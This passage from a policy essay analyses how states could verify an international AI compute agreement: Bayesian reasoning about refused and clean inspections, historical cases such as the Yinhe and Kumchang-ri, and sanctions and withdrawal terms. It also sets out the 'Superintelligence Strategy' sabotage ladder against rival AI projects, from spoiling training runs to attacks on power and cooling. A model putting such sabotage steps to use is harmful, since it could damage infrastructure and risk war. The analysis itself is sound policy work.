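The terms of the visit matter more than the explanation. If inspectors demanded to see everything, perhaps 60% of innocent states would refuse, and a refusal would raise the probability for State B only to 33%. If inspectors asked only to count chips, with everything else covered, perhaps 9% of innocent states would refuse, and a refusal would raise the probability to 77%. This kind of managed access makes a refusal more informative because it removes most of the innocent reasons for refusing. North Korea's refusal was so damaging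 partly because the country turned down an offer to protect its military secrets.

### Three searches that found nothing

In the summer of 1993, US officials believed that the Chinese container ship *Yinhe* was taking two ingredients of poison gas to Iran. John Tkacik, then a China analyst at the State Department, recalls that his colleagues considered the intelligence "solid gold" (van Heijst 2018, *Spy vs. Spy*, an edited oral history). Customs officers in Singapore found the suspect container on the ship's cargo list but could not open it because the containers stood too close together. China denied the accusation and at first refused an inspection, but later agreed to a joint search in the Saudi port of Dammam. The suspect container held toys and ballpoint pens, and the search found neither chemical in any of the ship's 600 containers.

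Some US officials still believed that the chemicals had been on board and that the crew had secretly unloaded or dumped them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *No Chemicals on Chinese Vessel, State Dept. Says*. The directors of the Chinese shipping line called this "absolutely impossible" in the South China Morning Post's *Legal action threat over Yinhe search*. In 1994 Hua Di, a former Chinese missile engineer working at Stanford, said his sources in China had told him that the chemicals were on the original loading list but Chinese customs had stopped them, according to the Stanford University News Service's *U.S. caught in its own game playing on arms control, scholar says*. His account is second-hand, but it would explain how good intelligence could lead to a search that found nothing. Tkacik says his colleagues never worked out whether China had set them up or the container had missed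 the ship.

Evidence about State B's hall could go out of date in the same way. The requesting state should check it again just before the inspectors set out. If the search finds nothing, that should not automatically discredit the source.

In 1998, US intelligence agencies suspected that North Korea was digging an underground reactor or reprocessing plant at Kumchang-ri. They had satellite images of a huge excavation but no proof of what it was for. North Korea asked for $300 million to let Americans in. In March 1999, it agreed to a visit, around the time Washington promised more food aid, though US officials denied paying for access. An American team spent several days there in May and found a large complex of empty tunnels. The State Department announced in June that the site contained neither a reactor nor a reprocessing plant, finished or under construction, and that its layout did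 not suit a North Korean-type reactor. A second visit in 2000 found nothing new.

The months of bargaining over access to Kumchang-ri did little harm to the search, since North Korea could not have removed a half-built reactor without leaving obvious traces. Finding nothing on a delayed visit to a data hall would be much weaker evidence of innocence, because State B could remove its servers in a night. If paying for access became normal, a poor state could also profit from building sites that look suspicious.

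In Iraq, inspectors had far more access but less influence on what happened next. The United States and Britain said in 2002 that Iraq still had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. They relied on defectors, intercepted conversations, satellite images and gaps in Iraq's accounts of its weapons. Blix, who by then led the UN's inspectors for chemical and biological weapons, told the Security Council in January 2003 that Iraq's figures left about 6,500 chemical bombs unaccounted for.

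From late November 2002 to mid-March 2003, Blix's teams made more than 700 inspections at about 400 sites and found no stockpiles. The IAEA reported on 7 March that it had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. Blix said the same day that the remaining work would take months. The US-led invasion began on 20 March. American investigators who searched the country afterwards found no stockpiles either, and concluded that Iraq had destroyed its chemical weapons in 1991. Iraq had kept too few records to prove that it had done so.

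A state that scraps AI chips without keeping the remains or the paperwork could end up in Iraq's position, unable to account for what is missing however many data halls it opens to inspectors. Iraq also faced an accuser that had already made up its mind. US Secretary of State Colin Powell told the Security Council in February 2003 that Iraq was moving weapons out of the inspectors' way. Someone who thinks a guilty state would always manage this will expect inspectors to find nothing whether or not the state is guilty, so clean visits won't change their mind. The parties to an AI agreement should therefore require the requesting state to say before a visit what result would satisfy it.

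### How much a clean visit proves

How much an inspection that finds nothing should lower suspicion depends on how likely the inspectors were to find a breach if there was one. If that chance was 95%, a hall with a breach would pass 5% of the time and a hall without one would always pass, so the likelihood ratio of a clean result is 0.05. For State B, the odds of a breach fall from 16:49 to 0.8:49, a probability of 1.6%. If the inspectors had only a 50% chance of finding a breach, because they arrived late or could open only a few racks, the probability falls only to 14%.

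The last column of the table starts from 62%, the figure with an independent informant.

| What happens | Starting from 25% | Starting from 62% |
|---|---|---|
| State B refuses | 49% | 83% |
| Clean visit with a 95% chance of finding a breach | 1.6% | 8% |
| Clean visit with a 50% chance | 14% | 45% |

The illustrative thresholds for State B's case were a 2% probability of illicit compute for a question, 4% for a remote check and 10% for a visit. If the probability started at 25%, a thorough visit that found nothing would close the case. A weak one would leave enough suspicion to justify a second visit. If that visit also found nothing, and had an independent 50% chance of detecting illicit compute if it was there, the probability would fall to about 8%, low enough to rely on remote checks. But the second visit would add almost nothing if State B kept the same room locked both times.

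State B might also refuse for three weeks and then admit the inspectors. If the delay had cut their chance of finding a breach to 50% and they found nothing, the refusal and the clean visit together would leave the probability of a breach at 33%, higher than before anyone asked for a visit. An innocent state would therefore benefit from admitting inspectors quickly, and the agreement should make this easy.

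### Responses short of force

A state that refuses access may still be willing to answer questions. Under the agreement by Scher and colleagues, it would have to acknowledge another party's concern within 36 hours and provide clarification within five days. State B could use this time to explain its objection, such as a military tenant, and propose other ways to settle the suspicion. If its objection is genuine, it should be able to accept a count by two inspectors or a chip check at the door.

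The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran set a deadline for arguments of this kind. If the IAEA suspected undeclared nuclear work at some location, it would first ask Iran for an explanation. If the explanation was not good enough, it could request access, which started a clock:

1. Iran and the IAEA had 14 days to agree on access or on another way to resolve the concern.
2. If they failed, a commission of the deal's members had seven days to decide what Iran must do. Five of its eight votes were enough.
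3. Iran then had three days to do it.

The United States, Britain, France, Germany and the European Union had five votes, so Iran could not block a decision even with support from Russia and China. An AI agreement could usefully copy this voting rule, but not the 24-day period. Nuclear material tends to leave traces that are hard to clean up, whereas State B could empty its hall in under a day. In 24 days the hall could also exceed MIRI's training limit about 40 times over. A period this long would work only if outside officials could watch the exits from the first hour.

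If State B still refuses, other states can stop selling it chips or restrict its access to their markets. The threat is strong in the invented case because State B makes no AI chips and has imported 400,000 H100e. It would be weaker against China, which produces its own. Exporters could also make chips that stop working unless several governments renew the chips' licences. Scher and colleagues mention both this and switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's clusters as ways to discourage states from leaving an agreement. Neither measure would affect older chips in a hidden hall, and few armed forces would accept a switch in their own data centers that a rival could use against them.

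Economic pressure can make a dispute worse. When the Security Council discussed sanctions against North Korea, the country warned that it would treat them as an act of war. Sanctions are more likely to work if the target knows exactly how to end them. For a state suspected of hiding AI compute, that would mean admitting inspectors to one data hall.

The other parties could also suspend the agreement, but that might hurt them more than it hurts State B. In the invented case, State B has declared 350,000 H100e and is suspected of hiding 20,000. If the agreement were suspended, inspectors would no longer be able to monitor the declared hardware, which is more than 17 times the amount they suspect is hidden. The other parties should instead withhold the agreement's benefits from State B, such as chip purchases, and continue inspections for as long as State B allows them.

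Under the nuclear deal with Iran, if a party to the deal complained of serious non-performance, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so Iran's friends on the Council could not block the sanctions. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned the following month. But the United States and China are unlikely to accept such a mechanism against themselves.

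North Korea responded to pressure by announcing that it would leave the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Scher and colleagues propose terms to discourage states from leaving an AI agreement. A state would have to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, ship its large clusters abroad or disable them under supervision. These terms are much tougher than those of the chemical and nuclear treaties. But a government that is leaving in order to build forbidden AI is unlikely to give up its chips first, and Scher and colleagues admit that barriers to withdrawal are hard to create in practice. If the government kept its chips, other states would have to either tolerate the cluster or use force.

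### Force and sabotage

The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues at MIRI would openly allow force. Article XII lets a party take "Protective Actions" when there is credible evidence that somebody is developing superintelligence, or is about to, in breach of the core rules. These include cyberattacks, the seizure of chips, and military strikes on AI hardware. They must be necessary and proportionate, and except in emergencies they must come after sanctions and an appeal to the Security Council. The attacker must say publicly what would make it stop, and may not use the action to take territory or change a regime. Other parties promise not to retaliate, and the Executive Council reviews each action, apparently after it has begun.

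Refusing an inspection would not by itself trigger Article XII, because Scher and colleagues do not include violations of their inspection rules among the breaches that allow force. An attacker would still need credible evidence of work towards superintelligence, and an unregistered data hall alone does not provide it.

The legal objection to a strike is that a suspected cluster is not an armed attack, so self-defence would not normally justify one. Scher and colleagues answer that the danger is so large and could arrive so fast that self-defence may require acting first. A treaty could record its members' agreement with this view, but the UN Charter prevails over any conflicting treaty, and states outside the agreement would not have consented to it.

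Military strikes can damage known facilities but make it harder to learn about any others, as happened in Iraq and Iran. After the United States and Britain bombed Iraq in 1998, Iraq kept UN inspectors out for almost four years. Iran suspended its cooperation with the IAEA soon after the strikes on its nuclear sites in June 2025.

A strike on State B's hall would also carry a high risk of error. If bombing an innocent hall were nine times as harmful as leaving a guilty one alone, a strike would need a probability of breach above 90%. After State B's refusal, the probability is 49%, or 83% with an independent informant. But someone who thinks a missed breach could end humanity might reverse the ratio, which would lower the threshold to 10%. The probability for State B's hall was already above 10% before anyone requested access, so this threshold would have allowed a strike without a request.

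Scher and colleagues reply that force is a last resort, and that governments facing such a danger would use it whatever a treaty said. They argue that writing it into the treaty makes the threat clearer and lets the parties limit it. This is a reasonable argument for the limits. But if the council reviews strikes by consensus, the same way it approves inspections, the United States or China could block any criticism of its own attack.

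*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that deterrence can work without a treaty. It says a great power would sabotage a rival's AI project rather than let the rival gain permanent dominance, or lose control of a dangerous system while trying. Since each power knows the others would do this, none should try for dominance. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and says it already describes the situation of the leading AI powers.

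"Superintelligence Strategy" describes how sabotage would escalate in steps. Spies would first learn about the project, then insiders or hackers would secretly spoil its training runs. Open cyberattacks on cooling or power could follow, and finally missiles, which the paper considers probably unnecessary. It advises governments to agree on these steps, so that nobody mistakes a limited attack for the start of a war, and to build large data centers far from cities.

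According to Hendrycks and colleagues, the threat of sabotage gives states leverage to demand inspections. A state that lets its rivals inspect a data center can show that the center runs ordinary services, and so spare it from attack. Hendrycks and colleagues also suggest that AI systems might one day do the inspecting and report only whether the project keeps to its declared limits.

But the same threat of sabotage also gives State B a reason to refuse, because an inspector who learns where the power and cooling lines run also learns where to attack them. Coe and Vaynman model this conflict between transparency and security, and a standing threat of sabotage makes it worse. Checks by an AI system could help, but the inspected state would have to trust that system, and Hendrycks and colleagues themselves call the idea speculative.

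MAIM also fits a case like State B's poorly, because it is meant for projects that threaten the balance of power, and 20,000 hidden H100e would rarely do that alone. Training runs often go wrong anyway, which Hendrycks and colleagues see as an advantage because it helps disguise covert sabotage. But a nervous government could also mistake a series of ordinary failures for an attack and retaliate.

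The legal position is also weak, because a state outside any AI agreement does not give others grounds for countermeasures by training a large model. Hendrycks and colleagues rely on a prediction of how frightened governments will behave, and that prediction may be right even if the behaviour is unlawful. They also expect the stalemate only to delay superintelligence. The sabotaged state could repair its data hall, buy new chips or move the work elsewhere, so its rivals would have to keep finding and attacking its projects. Each attack would risk war between nuclear powers.

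### Putting right a false accusation

After the *Yinhe* search, China demanded a public apology and $13 million in damages, according to the Los Angeles Times' *China Asks U.S. Apology, Damages for Search of Ship*. The State Department called the inconvenience "unfortunate" and thanked China for its cooperation. It refused both demands, according to the South China Morning Post's *Yinhe incident shows US in a bad light*.

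The refusal saved money but did lasting damage to US credibility. Chinese officials immediately used the case to cast doubt on American claims that China had sold missile parts to Pakistan, for which Washington had just imposed sanctions. Tkacik says they kept citing the *Yinhe* as a reason to disregard US intelligence. He points out that China's record on weapons exports was still very problematic at the time, so one false alarm made it easier to dismiss accusations that may have been true.

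An AI agreement should therefore settle the remedies in advance. If inspectors find no breach after a thorough search, the council should say so publicly and plainly. The accuser should not have to apologise for an honest mistake, since some needless visits are unavoidable, but it should still pay the direct costs, as a warship's government does after a mistaken boarding at sea. An accuser that invented evidence should also apologise and lose its right to request visits for some time.

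Confidentiality would limit the harm. Hua Di thought Washington should have warned Beijing privately instead of going public once the ship was at sea. American officials said they had begun privately and that China made the dispute public. An AI agreement could require both sides to keep the request secret until the inspectors report, unless the inspected state refuses them entry.

The inspected state also needs protection from repeated requests. Second visits should remain possible, because State B could fill a hall with chips the week after inspectors cleared it, but they should require new evidence dated after the last visit. How strong that evidence must be depends on how good the last visit was. After the thorough clean visit, which left a probability of 1.6%, reaching the 10% bar again would take evidence about seven times as likely to come from an illicit hall as from a legitimate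 one. After the weak visit, which left 14%, the old evidence would still be enough, and State B could avoid a second visit only by giving better access during the first.
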